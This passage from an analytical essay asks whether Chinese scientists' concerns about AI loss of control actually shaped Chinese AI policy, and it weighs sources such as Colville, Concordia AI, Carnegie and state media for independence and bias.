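Officials may have given the experts a platform because their advice was convenient, in which case the experts put into words what officials had already decided. The state appoints its advisory committees, party staff vet lectures to the Politburo, and Chinese university presidents are usually party officials. A professor whose views embarrassed the leadership would probably not be chosen to advise it.

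Bengio has warned that openly releasing powerful models could lead to catastrophe. When Fu Ying announced CnAISDA in the *South China Morning Post*, she argued that open models might be easier to misuse but that their transparency made problems easier to find. Most of China's leading models are open, so her position suited Chinese industry and diplomacy. Fu had also led work on AI principles in 2019 that said AI should be safe and controllable. Xi had used those words a year earlier, so the idea seems to have passed from him to her.

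But the experts have kept their access while asking for more caution than the leadership has accepted, which suggests that officials did not simply select experts who agreed with them. Yao signed a letter calling for a pause on superintelligence. In February 2026, Zeng gave an interview to a *People's Daily* commentator about the impact of superintelligence and a letter of this kind. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried the interview under the words "Better slow than sorry". Five months later, Xi said that AI should gallop with both speed and stability.

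Experts can still influence policy when officials select them. Officials who want a paragraph on AI ethics may not care much what each clause says, in which case the committee they appoint decides. The 2021 clause on human control probably came about this way.

It is harder to tell whether a committee without Xue and his colleagues would have written the same thing. A different chair might have produced norms that covered bias and privacy but not human control. But by 2021 foreign lists of AI principles often mentioned human oversight, and another committee could have borrowed the idea from them. This uncertainty is the main reason not to grade the Initiative higher than "likely".

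### Is Chinese "AI safety" the same thing?

Alex Colville of China Media Project objected in 2025 that foreigners had been too quick to see agreement between China and the West. He named Sheehan, who had argued that official uses of anquan were beginning to include existential risks, and Singer, who had found a "surprising consensus" on safeguards between leading developers in the two countries. Singer based this on the safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024.

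Colville noted that 10 of those 17 companies had also contributed to the national standards on generative AI, which require developers to keep at least 2,000 test questions and update them monthly. One set of sample questions, partly created by a body that helped to draft the standards, treats advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power, and Taiwan's democratisation as an attack on national unity. When Colville asked three leading Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes on preserving Uyghur culture, Zhipu's and DeepSeek's named none. Alibaba's named some but added praise for the government's work. If this is what the companies mean by safety, their use of the same word proves very little.

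Sheehan and Singer's other work gives a partial answer and shows that they and Colville agree on more than their headlines suggest. Sheehan and Singer both accept that content security drives China's binding rules, though they also saw growing attention to loss of control in Framework 2.0. Singer and colleagues had already written that people worried about catastrophic risk were a minority in Chinese AI policy.

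The commitments support Singer somewhat. Zhipu had signed an international version at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and two more Chinese companies joined later. When CAICT asked the signatories of the Chinese version to explain how they assessed risk, it pointed them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies for dangerous capabilities, which would be of no use to a company that only wanted to censor its chatbot. However, the Seoul version put more emphasis than the Chinese one on defining when a risk becomes unacceptable.

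Colville's objection matters most to the causal claim where a text uses anquan and little else, as the plenum clause does. It matters much less for passages about AI staying under human control or copying itself, because these couldn't be rules about what chatbots say. But he is right about binding rules. None of the 31 risks that companies must test for is about loss of control, and at least one would be if the scientists had changed the binding rules as much as they may have changed the Frameworks.

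### Does academic debate affect policy?

More broadly, Geopolitechs wrote in September 2025 that many academic discussions of AI governance "seem to have limited influence on actual policymaking". What has happened so far to the scholars' model laws supports this.

The same article describes how TC260 gathered suggestions from across the AI community for Framework 1.0, so Geopolitechs evidently did not think officials ignored specialists. A researcher who comments on a regulator's draft is far more likely to succeed than a professor who publishes a model law, because the regulator has already decided to write the document, while the professor is trying to change the agenda.

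Sheehan's research on earlier rules is the best reply to Geopolitechs, because the clause on delivery workers shows that outside ideas can change a binding Chinese rule. But the magazine article that led to this clause described harm that millions of people could recognise, and the state gave up nothing by addressing it. Experts on loss of control had no comparable story before 2026, and some of what they want would slow an industry that the leadership is trying to speed up.

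In June 2025, Singer and colleagues suggested watching the World AI Conference in July to see how seriously top leaders engaged with frontier safety and whether concrete commitments followed. Li Qiang and CnAISDA's speakers did raise safety there, but no known rule from the following year required a company to test for loss of control. By that measure, the experts had gained attention but not yet much policy.

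### Who is telling the story?

Much of the English-language record comes from Concordia AI, which also takes part in the events it reports. Its newsletter for early 2025 came out late because its staff were busy with the Paris summit, where CnAISDA was launched. That April it co-hosted a session on AI safety for Singaporean officials, a workshop on deception and loss of control for 25 to 30 specialists, and a social event for more than 130 people. It has also hosted forums where the scientists spoke, helped write the first International AI Safety Report, joined TC260's working group, and accepted payment from DeepSeek for an assessment.

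These connections give Concordia AI information that outsiders lack. They also give it reasons to present Chinese concern about frontier risk as serious and growing, since its work depends on people in China and abroad believing that cooperation is worthwhile. Concordia AI looks for mentions of frontier risk to include in its newsletter, and a reader who sees only those passages could easily forget how much Chinese writing on AI is about factories, chips and jobs.

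In practice, the newsletter's reporting is fairly careful. For example, it noted that the CICIR essay did not explicitly address loss of control. It usually describes a document first, then discusses what the document might mean under a separate heading. The description is generally more reliable than the discussion, as the treatment of Chen's 2025 essay suggests.

The bigger danger is counting Concordia AI as several sources. In DigiChina's forum on the Politburo's 2025 session, Toner and Concordia AI's contributors are not fully independent sources, because part of Toner's argument rested on a description of Zheng Nanning that she credited to Concordia AI. Her judgement was still her own and differed from theirs.

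The Carnegie Endowment's interviews are the best evidence on how CnAISDA came about, but most of the people who can describe a successful lobbying campaign took part in it and may overstate their own importance. Colville also noted that two scientists who contributed to the content standards had written a paper on international AI safety with Sheehan and Singer. Carnegie's account may still be right, but its researchers have worked with some of the people they study. Colville's own organisation studies Chinese media and propaganda, so it is well placed to notice censorship and perhaps less likely to look for anything else.

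Chinese state media pose the opposite problem, because many articles can have a single origin. On 1 December 2026 the *People's Daily* published *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系*, an essay by Zhang Hongshi, head of the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences. Zhang names "system loss of control" as a danger to public safety and asks for human backup in high-risk systems. But Zhang begins by quoting Xi's July speech and calls Xi's words the fundamental guide. After a leader has spoken, dozens of officials and scholars may repeat the same phrase within months, and their repetition is not new evidence of where the leader got it.
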